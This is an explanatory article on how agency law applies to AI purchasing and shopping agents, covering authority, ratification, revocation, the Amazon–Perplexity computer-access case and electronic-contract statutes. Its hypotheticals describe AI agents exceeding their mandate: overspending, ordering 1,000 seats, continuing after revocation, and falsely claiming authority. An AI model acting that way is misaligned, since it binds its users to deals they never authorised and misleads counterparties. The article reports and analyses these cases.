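# How much legal authority an AI agent should hold: acting for others, interpreting contracts, and the limits of delegation

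## What it means for an AI agent to act for someone

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. Companies use AI agents to compare suppliers, negotiate prices and buy software, and some consumers now use them to shop. The law of agency developed to settle who owes what to whom when one person acts for another. Companies, courts and lawmakers now have to work out how much legal power software should hold when it acts for someone.

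The word "agent" has different meanings in computing and in law, so calling software an "AI agent" gives it no legal status. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) defines an AI agent as an artificial entity that changes its environment in line with an objective. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of US agency law that courts and legislatures widely consult, defines agency as a relationship between two persons. One agrees that the other, the agent, will act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent owes loyalty to the person they act for. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) capitalizes "Agent" only for the legal role and notes that most AI agents today are not Agents in that sense.

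Agency involves a principal (a person or company), an agent who acts on the principal's behalf, and a counterparty, the outsider who deals with the agent, such as a seller. Law books usually call the counterparty the "third party". When someone uses an AI agent, the user takes the principal's role and the software takes the agent's. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) divides the legal consequences of agency into the duties that principal and agent owe each other and the effects of the agent's dealings on outsiders. A seller cares mostly about the effects on outsiders, because they determine whether it has a customer.

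### A firm, its purchasing agent and a seller

Suppose a firm of 100 people tells its AI purchasing agent, "Renew our software licences on the best terms. Spend no more than $50,000 in total." The seller does not know the limit.

The firm has set the goal and let the software choose how to reach it, which Cheong and colleagues regard as the defining change from earlier programs. It has not told the agent whether a three-year contract at a lower yearly price counts as "best terms", or whether the agent may switch to another product. A human buyer would face similar gaps. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students, gives the example of a brake repair. The customer need not authorise each turn of the wrench, and nobody would take the request as permission to open a laboratory for new braking technology. The questions that come up in practice fall between these extremes,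 such as whether the mechanic may order parts.

Limits on an agent's authority look easier to apply when they are sums of money. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent with $100 to spend on overnight delivery by 10 a.m. Given recent trouble with the post, the agent would probably stay within its authority if it chose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service. A human agent who spent $150 might have to pay the extra $50 personally.

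The terms of art below recur throughout the subject.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | What the principal has asked and allowed the agent to do, in whatever words or settings | Renew the licences on the best terms, for at most $50,000 |
| Scope | The boundary of the mandate: which acts, sums, times, resources and purposes it covers | A $60,000 renewal falls outside it |
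| Actual authority | Power to bind the principal that the principal has given to the agent, expressly or by implication | A human buyer with the same instruction would have it for a $45,000 renewal |
| Apparent authority | Power to bind the principal that arises because the principal's conduct led the counterparty reasonably to believe in the agent's authority | The firm tells the seller that its agent handles renewals and mentions no limit |
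| Ratification | The principal's later adoption of an act that the agent had no authority to do | The firm learns of the $60,000 renewal and decides to keep it |
| Revocation | Withdrawal of authority already given | The firm tells the agent to stop buying |
| Attenuation | Passing on authority in a narrower form than one holds it | The purchasing agent gives a second agent $5,000, for design software only |
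| Attribution | The rule that determines whose act the output of an automated system is | Whether the software's acceptance counts as the firm's |

Attribution does not by itself settle liability, meaning who pays if something goes wrong. Liability may also involve the developer, which builds the AI model or the agent, and the deployer, which puts it to use. One company can be both.

### Authority and permission

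Authority is a power over someone's legal position, and courts recognise it. Permission is what a computer system lets an account do, and the system enforces it by executing or refusing commands. Either can exist without the other, although people often use the words interchangeably.

Suppose a manager asks an employee to cancel the firm's subscription to a design tool. The employee logs in and finds that her account can open agreements but cannot cancel them. She has authority and no permission. A week later the manager asks her only to compare prices for a replacement, and lends her the finance director's login so that she can see old invoices. That account can accept offers of any size. If she accepts one, the system will process the order, although nobody gave her authority to buy. (The seller may still be able to hold the firm to the deal, through apparent authority.)

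The same mismatch arises with software. In May, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced an interface that lets programs accept offers, update purchase orders and manage agreements on AWS Marketplace, its shop for business software. AWS also offers narrower permissions, such as read-only access to agreement cancellation requests, which the Marketplace buyer guide's change log lists for March 2026. If the firm of 100 people gave its purchasing agent full access to the interface and set no spending cap there, the $50,000 limit would exist only in the instruction.

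Permission can also be narrower than the mandate, often because the counterparty's system refuses the agent. Amazon blocks outside shopping agents from its retail site, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), so such an agent cannot buy a kettle there even if a customer has explicitly told it to. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that banks have also begun to shut external agents out of customer accounts. It quotes a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, who explained that banks have no agreed standard for verifying an agent or establishing what the customer authorised.

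Blycha and colleagues conclude that current technical protocols can establish that an AI agent exists and that some system granted it access, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. For example, a login token proves that a system issued it, but not what the manager said. Blycha and colleagues promote a public registry of AI agents, so they have reason to stress this gap, but the point does not depend on their proposal.

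Companies tend to treat this as a question of permissions. According to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, wrote in November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and that many jobs call for fewer. His rule limits what the agent can do but doesn't guarantee that it stays within its mandate, because an employee's account may allow far more than her instructions do, as with the borrowed login above.

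### Three different powers

"Real-time legal authority" can refer to three powers that have little in common beyond their speed.

An agent may have the power to create new obligations for its principal. When the purchasing agent accepts a seller's offer, the firm owes $45,000. A contract also needs the other side's agreement, but software can act for both sides. Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas* (2026) describes Project Deal, an experiment by the AI developer Anthropic in which AI agents represented 69 employees in an internal market. The agents closed 186 deals for more than 500 items, worth over $4,000 in total, with no human taking part in the negotiations. The legal effect is less certain outside such an experiment. Blycha and colleagues quote Anthropic's November 2026 filing for its stock-market listing, in which the company told investors that "it is unclear whether,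 and under what circumstances" an AI agent's actions bind the user.

An agent may also exercise rights that its principal already holds under a contract. It might terminate a licence, reject a supplier's claim for late fees or refuse a defective delivery. Such acts usually don't need the other party's consent to take effect, as with a valid notice of termination. They do depend on how the contract is read, and if the purchasing agent ends a licence that the firm had no right to end, the firm may itself be in breach. An instruction to "renew" can involve either this power or the power to contract. The agent exercises an existing right if the old contract contains an option to extend, but has to make a new contract if the old one has run out.

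An AI system that decides a dispute between two parties acts for neither of them. Suppose the seller claims that 120 people have used the firm's 100 licences, and both companies have agreed in advance that an AI system will read the contract and rule on the extra charge. The system's power rests on the consent of both companies, much as an arbitrator's does. The American Law Institute states that an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, and a decision-maker who did that for one side would be unfit for the role. The terms "principal" and "agent" therefore fit this power badly, even when the same AI model could exercise all three powers.

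### Why speed matters

A contract normally forms when one side accepts the other's offer, whether or not a manager has seen it. The same applies to a human buyer with authority to sign, but an AI agent can make many contracts overnight, and several copies of it can work at once.

If the purchasing agent accepts three renewals at 2 a.m., for $62,000 in total, the seller may issue the licence keys and send an invoice before the manager reads a summary at nine. She can then ratify the purchases, dispute them or ask for a refund, but she can no longer prevent them. The seller may already have turned away other work or paid a sales commission. Revoking the agent's authority helps only with future purchases. Under the American Law Institute's rules, revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it, and ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority.

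Blycha and colleagues compare the person responsible for an AI agent to a parent. A parent can supervise a child because the two act at the same speed, but the person responsible for an AI agent cannot follow each act across many running copies and is held liable afterward. US law already calls software that works this way an "electronic agent". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted, defines the term in part as acting "without review or action by an individual", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains.

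Buyers also want speed. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) quotes Matt Yanchyshyn, an AWS vice president, on an agent that is building a website and needs a sign-in service from an outside vendor. He thinks nobody should have to approve that choice before the agent starts a free trial or pays for a month. A free trial started by mistake lapses with little harm, but a mistaken termination can leave 100 people without their software before the working day begins.

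### What agents may do for companies today

Companies already let software commit them to deals, within limits the companies set. By July 2026 AI agents were negotiating supplier contracts and closing deals while their users were still unsure how much authority to grant, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). The closest match to the firm of 100 people is AWS Marketplace. Since November its customers can give an agent a budget for certain products and write rules for which purchases go to a person. Yanchyshyn told Shao that a company may keep "a human handoff on everything" or let agents buy some categories of product on their own, and that the buyer is responsible for setting the limits.

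*AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software* (Haranas, 2026) describes a payment connection that lets agents buy selected products and adds the charge to the customer's existing AWS bill, under the budgets and controls the finance team already uses. Customers can also buy through Agent Mode, a conversational assistant, where a human still confirms the purchase at checkout.

Companies tend to let AI agents handle larger sums as they gain experience with them. 鲍, in *企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, reports on an October 2026 interview with Vladimir Keil, head of Lio, a start-up that sells purchasing agents. Keil said that no customer begins with a fully autonomous negotiator. Staff first approve every round of bargaining, on deals of perhaps $10,000 or $20,000. Customers later let the agent act with more autonomy on larger deals, moving from thousands of dollars to tens and even hundreds of thousands.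 Specialists stay involved in supplier contracts worth hundreds of millions. Keil is a vendor describing his own customers, but Bill Fitzgerald of Vanta, a compliance-software company, similarly told Shao that he expects agents to make more small, frequent purchases alone and a human to remain involved in every deal of seven figures or more.

### What agents may do for consumers today

Consumer agents have less freedom. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for a limited group of paying US subscribers. According to the Polish report *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*, the agent pays only after the user checks the goods, the amount and the card, and confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI plans to add spending limits within which the agent could buy more independently. Walmart announced a similar choice in October. Its customers approve each purchase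 by default but can set a cap instead (the company's examples are $50, $100 and $200). Walmart may still ask for approval below the cap.

Sales completed by AI agents remain small. Digiday's *Welcome to the agentic commerce quarter* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm eMarketer that US retail sales completed by agents from start to finish will reach $1.44 billion in 2026. Interest in AI as a shopping aid is much wider. According to The Business Times' *Who picked this gift* (2026), 58% of Americans surveyed by Goldman Sachs said they would use AI tools for their holiday shopping.

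Far fewer would let the software buy unchecked. Okta, which sells identity and access software, found that 31% of consumers were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first, while 41% would not do so at all, Digiday reports. The Paypers' *Zeta survey on AI holiday shopping* covers 2,000 US adults who already use AI to shop. Only 9% would let AI buy gifts within a budget without reviewing each one, 50% would let it buy if they approved every purchase, and 40% preferred to buy for themselves. The 31% and 9% figures are not directly comparable, because Okta asked how likely people were to skip the review and Zeta offered approval of each purchase as an alternative.

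## Legal authority, and whether software can hold it

Suppose the purchasing agent signs a three-year contract at $16,000 a year. The $48,000 total is under the firm's $50,000 limit, but every earlier contract ran for one year and the manager expected another one-year contract. If a human buyer had signed, a US court could find authority for the contract in what the firm told the buyer, what it led the seller to believe, or how it behaved after learning of the contract. Judges developed these rules for people, and lawyers disagree about how far they apply to software.

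### Actual authority

Under the American Law Institute's definition, a buyer has actual authority if, when signing, they reasonably believe that the firm wants them to sign, and that belief accords with what the firm has communicated to them. The buyer must actually hold the belief, and it must rest on the firm's own words or conduct, so a seller's assurance that "your company always takes three years" cannot create actual authority.

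Express authority covers the acts that the principal names. Here, the firm authorised a renewal and set a spending limit. The contract is within that limit whether "in total" means the price of the whole contract or this year's spending, although it leaves only $2,000 for any other licences the firm has to renew from the same budget. The instruction does not specify the length of the contract.

Implied authority covers acts that the principal's instructions do not mention. Under the rule reproduced in Open Casebook, an agent has actual authority to perform acts "designated or implied" in what the principal has communicated, and to take steps that the principal's objectives require, as the agent reasonably understands them. A mechanic who has agreed to repair the brakes may therefore order ordinary brake parts.

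Whether a human buyer would have implied authority to sign for three years depends on the surrounding facts. It would support the buyer's authority if the firm had taken a three-year deal from another supplier and praised the buyer for it, but a manager's comment last month that the firm might switch products in the spring would weigh against it. Authority can also end without anyone withdrawing it. According to the American Law Institute, it ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. For example, a buyer who reads that the firm is about to dismiss half its staff should not commit the firm to 100 licences for three years.

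Some laws also require a signed record of the agent's authority for certain contracts. Where such a law applies, a spoken instruction does not bind the firm unless the firm led the seller to reasonably believe that the agent had authority, and the seller relied on that belief to its detriment.

### Belief and understanding in software

These tests depend on what the agent believes and understands, and people disagree about whether an AI model does either. A court could avoid that dispute, and keep most of the test, by asking what a reasonable human buyer would have understood from the same instruction and files. Whether the court upheld the three-year contract would then depend on the firm's past purchases and the manager's remarks, much as it would if the agent were a person.

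However, the requirement of an actual belief would no longer apply, and that would change the result in some cases. A human buyer who knows that the firm wants a one-year contract, but signs for three years because the seller has promised him a commission, lacks actual authority, even if a less well-informed colleague with the same written instruction would have had it. With software, a court might look instead at any reasoning the model wrote out before it acted. A line such as "the user probably prefers one year, but three is cheaper" would be some evidence against the agent's authority, though it may not accurately explain why the model chose as it did.

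It is also harder to tell whose instructions the software followed. Actual authority has to come from the principal, but an AI agent works partly from instructions its developer wrote. Suppose the vendor has set the purchasing agent to prefer longer terms whenever they lower the yearly price. If the agent agreed to the three-year contract because of that default, the contract did not result from anything the firm communicated. One could argue that the firm adopted the default when it chose the product. That argument is reasonable if the vendor documented the default, but weak if the firm could not have known about it.

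### Apparent authority

Apparent authority protects the seller, who usually cannot see what the firm and its agent have said to each other. The seller's belief that the agent has authority must be reasonable and, under the American Law Institute's rules, traceable to the principal (here, the firm). If the firm has told the seller only that its purchasing agent handles renewals, the seller can reasonably assume that the agent may agree to a three-year renewal, but not to a twenty-year contract for 5,000 users.

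An agent cannot create apparent authority merely by claiming to have it. If the firm has communicated nothing to the seller, and the software writes "I am authorised to agree to three years," the seller's belief comes from the software alone. This matters to sellers because a language model can confidently claim authority whether or not anyone gave it any.

Apparent authority suits software better than actual authority does, because a court need only examine the seller's belief and the firm's conduct, not the agent's understanding. The American Law Institute's definition refers to "an agent or other actor", although its rule on capacity refers to persons. The hard part is deciding what counts as the firm's conduct. A firm that opens a marketplace account and gives the agent the login probably communicates something to sellers, but a login also works for someone who has borrowed or stolen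 it.

Under the American Law Institute's rule on estoppel, a firm that has communicated nothing may still be liable to a seller that justifiably changed its position, to its detriment, because it believed an agent was acting for the firm. This applies if the firm carelessly caused that belief, or knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. For example, a firm might forget about an old agent on an old account, learn that a supplier is reserving stock for the agent's orders, and do nothing.

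A firm cannot improve its position by staying hidden either. Suppose the agent deals in the name of a purchasing service and the seller does not know that it is acting for the firm. The firm cannot rely on a private limit on the agent's authority to escape a deal that would have appeared authorized had the seller known about the firm.

### When the seller does not hear of a revocation

On Monday the firm decides to change products and tells its human buyer to stop. On Tuesday the buyer signs the three-year renewal anyway. He no longer has actual authority, because he has notice of the revocation. But the seller has dealt with him for years and hasn't been told of the change, so under the American Law Institute's rules his apparent authority lasts until the seller can no longer reasonably believe in it. The firm probably has to honour the contract. It can seek to recover its loss from the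 buyer, because an agent has a duty to act only within actual authority, but it could have avoided the loss by emailing the seller on Monday.

If the buyer is software, it is unclear what counts as notice. The manager may type "stop buying" into one chat window while another copy of the agent, which started work on Friday, continues under the old instruction. A court could treat notice to one copy as notice to all, or look at each copy separately. The rules are designed for an agent with one memory and give little help. Cancelling the agent's login would stop new orders from every copy that uses it, but would not undo a contract already made. The firm would still need to write to the seller, who might not know about the cancellation, particularly if the agent had been negotiating by email.

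### Ratification

Ratification gives an unauthorised act the same effect as if the agent had had authority from the start. The firm can ratify in words, or through conduct that makes sense only if it has accepted the contract. If the manager reads the three-year contract, pays the first invoice and hands out the licence keys, a court would have good reason to find that the firm has ratified it. The firm must ratify the whole contract, so it cannot keep the price of $16,000 a year and refuse the second and third years.

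Ratification also requires knowledge of the material facts. If the agent's summary reads "Licences renewed, $16,000" and omits the term, a manager who approves it has not knowingly accepted a three-year contract. Similarly, an automated payment program may settle the invoice before any employee learns of the contract, and the seller would find it hard to argue that this payment shows the firm decided to keep the deal. The seller has a stronger case once someone at the firm learns the facts and lets the payments continue.

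### The argument that software is only a tool

Those who regard an AI agent as a tool usually start from the definition of agency as a relationship between two consenting persons. Software is not a legal person and cannot consent. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, concludes that a machine or computer program "cannot be an agent", even when it serves as an intermediary. *Agents Aren’t Agents* (2026), an anonymous conference submission that appears to be another version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, adds that AI systems cannot form agreements, hold property or forfeit licences. Programming a system to behave dutifully does not place it under a legal duty.

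The argument also rests on enforcement. An agent owes duties of loyalty, care and obedience, and a human agent who breaches them may lose money, reputation or future work, none of which software has. On this argument, if software cannot owe these duties, it cannot be a legal agent, and what it does is simply the act of the person who uses it.

This conclusion is useful in practice because it prevents companies from blaming their software. When Air Canada was sued over a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the idea.

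The law already separates the power to bind someone else from personal responsibility, which weakens the premise about enforcement. Under the American Law Institute's rules, any person may ordinarily receive the power to affect another's legal position, and the actor's own capacity determines only what duties and liabilities the actor takes on. A sixteen-year-old shop assistant can sell the shop's goods even if a court would not hold her to a contract of her own. Software is therefore excluded because it lacks legal personhood, which legislatures could change, and not because nobody can usefully sue it.

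The tool view also works badly for limits on authority. Suppose the firm told the seller about the $50,000 limit, and the seller talks the purchasing agent into a $60,000 renewal. If the buyer were human, the seller could not enforce the renewal, because it could not reasonably believe that the buyer had authority. If the software is only a tool, its acceptance is the firm's own act, and the firm needs some other ground for avoiding the contract, such as mistake. The rules on authority protect principals as well as sellers, and a strict tool view removes part of the principal's protection.

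### Agency law by analogy

Some writers want the law to treat software much more like a human agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who has called for taking the word "agent" seriously in its legal and social sense. It also cites a 2011 book by Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who concluded that the law would eventually have to accept increasingly independent software as a legal person.

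Desai and Riedl think this is a mistake. In computer science, an agent is an instrument that adds to what its user can do, while legal agency extends the principal's legal personality. They fear that people who overlook this difference will end up granting software personhood, with rights and liability shields, and that accountability will weaken. They still find agency law useful as a list of "harms to avoid and goals to meet", which engineers can address with their own methods.

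Desai and Riedl begin their argument for the analogy by noting that lawyers and computer scientists both need to get an agent to carry out imperfect instructions without straying from them. The more the software learns and the faster its surroundings change, the less a user can specify in advance. Agency law also covers an agent's effect on outsiders, which Desai and Riedl consider neglected in legal scholarship and absent from computer science's theory of agents. They add that computer science has no equivalent of the duties of loyalty and of avoiding conflicts of interest, and they propose that developers train models with those duties in mind.

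They rely largely on application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which one program makes requests of another, to set the boundaries of authority. US online retail, worth more than $1 trillion, already runs on such controls. A seller's API can reject every order above $50,000, whereas a human buyer might ignore the limit. They answer Noam Kolt's concern that users will struggle to monitor AI agents by arguing that software can be easier to monitor than people. They also want agents to explain their actions before and after taking them, so that users can stop or reverse a mistake.

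These proposals would help the firm more with its spending limit than with the three-year term. An interface can compare two numbers, but it cannot determine whether the manager would regard three years as "best terms". A good explanation before signing might have brought the question to her attention, but it would have caused the delay she wanted to avoid. Desai and Riedl describe their use of agency law as "soft law", which governments do not directly enforce, so it cannot settle whether the seller has a contract. The seller needs a legal rule for that, and apparent authority is a plausible candidate because a court can apply it without deciding what the software is.

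### Why the word "agent" can mislead users

*Agents Aren't Agents* warns that calling software an agent can mislead users. They may assume that it owes them loyalty, as a lawyer or financial adviser would. It may even seem more loyal than a person, because it has no career or bank account of its own to look after. But one company trains the model, another may host it and add standing instructions, and a third may build the product around it, all before the user types anything. A developer's instructions also generally override the user's request.

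It can be hard even to tell who acts for whom. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller asks an airline's AI agent for a flight from San Francisco to Seattle under $300. The software works for the airline, so the traveller is at best a third party to the transaction, though she may feel that she has hired a helper. In another example, a fictitious literary agency called LitAI assigns AI agents to pitch authors' books to publishers. If an author has a legal agent there, it is LitAI rather than the software.

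*Agents Aren't Agents* also rejects the idea that the software is LitAI's subagent, meaning someone an agent appoints to do part of the work. A subagent has to answer personally to the author and put the author's interests ahead of LitAI's, and the software can do neither. The provider would therefore have to be the agent and take full responsibility for what its software does. But providers can limit that responsibility, since parties can modify many of an agent's duties by contract, and terms of service often cap liability or send disputes to private arbitration.

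The paper is right that users may expect too much, but unlike agency law, it treats all divided control alike. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent has to follow only lawful instructions, so a model that refuses to forge a signature because its developer trained it to refuse is not being disloyal. A human agent may also serve two principals, or hold a conflicting interest, if the principal agrees after the agent has disclosed every material fact and dealt fairly.

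The serious cases involve hidden commercial interests. Suppose the purchasing agent's vendor earns a fee from sellers for each three-year contract and has set the software to favour those contracts. A human buyer who took such a fee without the firm's consent would breach the duty not to profit from the position. The firm could make the same complaint against the vendor only if it showed that the vendor was its agent or had accepted a similar duty in the contract. Most customers would do better to ask about such fees before they buy the software.

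### Whether a user can authorise what a platform forbids

In the examples so far, the seller has been willing to deal with the software. Amazon refuses to deal with some shopping agents, and its lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, shows that a customer's consent may do little to settle whether an agent can use a seller's site when the seller objects.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI feature that the courts call the Assistant. A customer who is logged in to Amazon can tell the Assistant to find and buy a product. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity declined to add an identifying label to the browser's requests, which would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025. According to Mondaq,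 Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and on a similar California statute. A company suing under the CFAA must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The CFAA is also a criminal law, so a broad reading of "access" could make ordinary users criminals.

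#### The injunction of 9 March 2026

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant off Amazon until trial. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, and that permission from Amazon's customers made no difference, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains.

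She followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures ran a service that sent messages through Facebook with its users' consent, and the court found it liable after Facebook had objected. No court had previously applied that precedent to an AI agent, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit suspended it while considering Perplexity's appeal (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

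#### The Ninth Circuit's decision of 4 August 2026

The Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside on the question of who had accessed Amazon's computers, which comes before the question of whether the access was authorised. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They then had to decide which person had used the tool to gain access.

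The judges concluded from the way Comet works that the customer had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The Assistant takes screenshots of what the customer's browser displays and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The browser on the customer's own machine then contacts Amazon. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

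The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* on the same ground, since that company's own systems had sent messages on Facebook. Ropes & Gray point out that the court in that case mostly discussed authorisation and assumed access without much analysis. The judges found a closer match in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, which concerned a browser extension that passively collected data already on the user's computer. The Assistant did more than that extension, but the company's servers did not contact the website in either case.

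The judges also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They feared that Amazon's theory could expose people to prosecution for using an AI browser. They reached the same result under California's statute, although it defines access more broadly. The other requirements for an injunction did not favour Amazon either. According to Cooley, the judges considered its evidence of harm weak and abstract, including the evidence that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price for a customer.

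EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision as correct on the law and the technology. The technical account is accurate, but it gives great weight to the fact that the customer's machine carried out the instructions for moving through the store, which Perplexity's servers had generated. If the servers had sent the requests to Amazon themselves, Perplexity might have been the one accessing Amazon, even though the customer could have typed the same words, bought the same kettle and noticed no difference.

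#### What the decision leaves open

The judges expressly declined to create "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They ruled only on access under the computer-crime statutes, at a preliminary stage and on the evidence then before them. Cooley notes that the result could differ if a company exercised more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly. If the 100-person firm's purchasing agent runs on the vendor's servers and logs in to a seller's website from there, the vendor cannot count on the protection that Perplexity received.

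Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's post, expects courts to examine more closely how providers assist their users. Nobody has yet defined the point at which the provider would become the party that legally acts. He also asks what the decision means for users, since it makes them the ones who enter Amazon's computers.

The judges wrote in a footnote that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service, and they did not hold that a customer can override Amazon's refusal. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* observes that those terms cover customers who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", so any breach is more likely to be the customer's than Perplexity's. It also argues, relying on the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, that breaking such terms is not hacking.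 If so, the customer would mainly risk a claim for breach of contract.

Contract claims can be expensive for a company that depends on access to a website. The data company hiQ Labs won a CFAA ruling against LinkedIn in the Ninth Circuit in 2022. But the district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping data and using fake profiles, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

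Agency law would not protect a customer who ignored Amazon's terms. Actual authority depends only on what passes between principal and agent, so a customer can authorize her software to buy a kettle on Amazon even if Amazon objects. That authority lets the software act in her place, but it cannot give the software a right of access that she lacks or oblige Amazon to accept the order. If her account terms require her to shop personally, she cannot give the software a right to shop through her account.

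#### The case since August

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case with a larger panel. It argued that the decision had weakened website owners' ability to set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" may enter secure systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

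Amazon then amended its complaint. It now alleges that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The allegation is unproven, but the August decision depended on the judges' understanding of how Comet worked. Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's AI, from its store, which it can do without winning a lawsuit.

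At a hearing on 20 November, Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the amended case. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that the judge indicated at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. Such a claim would avoid the problem that defeated Amazon in August, because employees are persons and Perplexity may be legally responsible for their conduct.

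*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 1 December 2026) reports that the judge has since dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Amazon still has to prove them. They would be stronger than the claims it lost in August if the Assistant on those devices reached Amazon through Perplexity's servers rather than the customer's own browser.

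## When a contract made by an agent binds its user

Suppose the firm of 100 people asks its purchasing agent to buy new design software, with one seat (a licence for one user) per employee. The agent orders 1,000 seats at $480 each, for a total of $480,000. The 100 seats the firm wanted would have cost $48,000, which is within its $50,000 limit. The seller knows how many people the firm employs. Nobody at the firm saw the order before the seller accepted it.

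The firm can contest the bill by denying that the order was its own act, or by admitting that it was and arguing that the seller may not enforce the contract. Statutes on electronic commerce leave little room for the first argument. The second is stronger because the seller had reason to notice the mistake.

### Contracts that no human has reviewed

Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can be valid even if software made it. Section 7001(h) of the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect "solely because" an electronic agent took part in forming it. The purchasing agent fits the Act's definition of an electronic agent, which OpenJurist reproduces, because no individual reviews its orders when it places them.

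The subsection applies only if the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN has no test for attribution, so a court has to look to other law. The Act also does not change the parties' other rights, so the firm can still argue that it made a mistake or that the seller deceived it.

A company that lets its agent negotiate by chat should save the chat. Most US states require contracts that cannot be performed within a year, such as a three-year licence, to be in writing. When a law requires a written contract, the U.S. Code allows a court to deny legal effect to an electronic record that the parties cannot store and reproduce accurately.

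State law addresses the same question in more detail. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), as enacted in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and a human can also form one. The order for 1,000 seats can therefore become a contract whether a salesperson or a program accepts it.

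The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has drafted a similar rule for other countries. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no natural person reviewed the steps that formed it. The article also covers steps taken under an existing contract, such as ending it. The accompanying guide for legislators gives the example of an automated system that rejects an insurance claim.

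These rules remove only one objection. If a contract requires a human signature for any order above $100,000, for example, the firm could still rely on that clause.

### Whose act the order was

Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. The seller can prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The official comment treats an electronic agent as a tool, so its acts count as those of the person who uses it. In the example, the seller would point to the firm's account, its login and its earlier purchases. The firm might be able to dispute that the order was its act if a thief had used the login, but not if its own agent placed the order.

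Under Article 7 of the Model Law, any procedure the parties have agreed on for attributing a system's actions takes priority. A marketplace's rules might provide, for instance, that every order from a verified account is attributed to the account holder. If the parties haven't agreed on a procedure, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

It may be unclear who that person is when one company supplies the software, another hosts it and a third gives it instructions. The test in UNCITRAL's guide is who has the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The firm set the purchasing agent's task and would have received the seats, so its link is stronger than the vendor's, even if the vendor runs the servers.

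The firm need not have known about the order. Article 7 also provides that nobody can escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. The firm would therefore lose its first argument under the Model Law, and very probably under UETA as well.

The answer changes if the firm has hired a purchasing consultancy that uses the AI agent. Article 7 would probably attribute the order to the consultancy, which chose and runs the system. The Model Law does not displace ordinary agency law, which would then determine whether the consultancy had bound the firm.

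### Attribution is not liability

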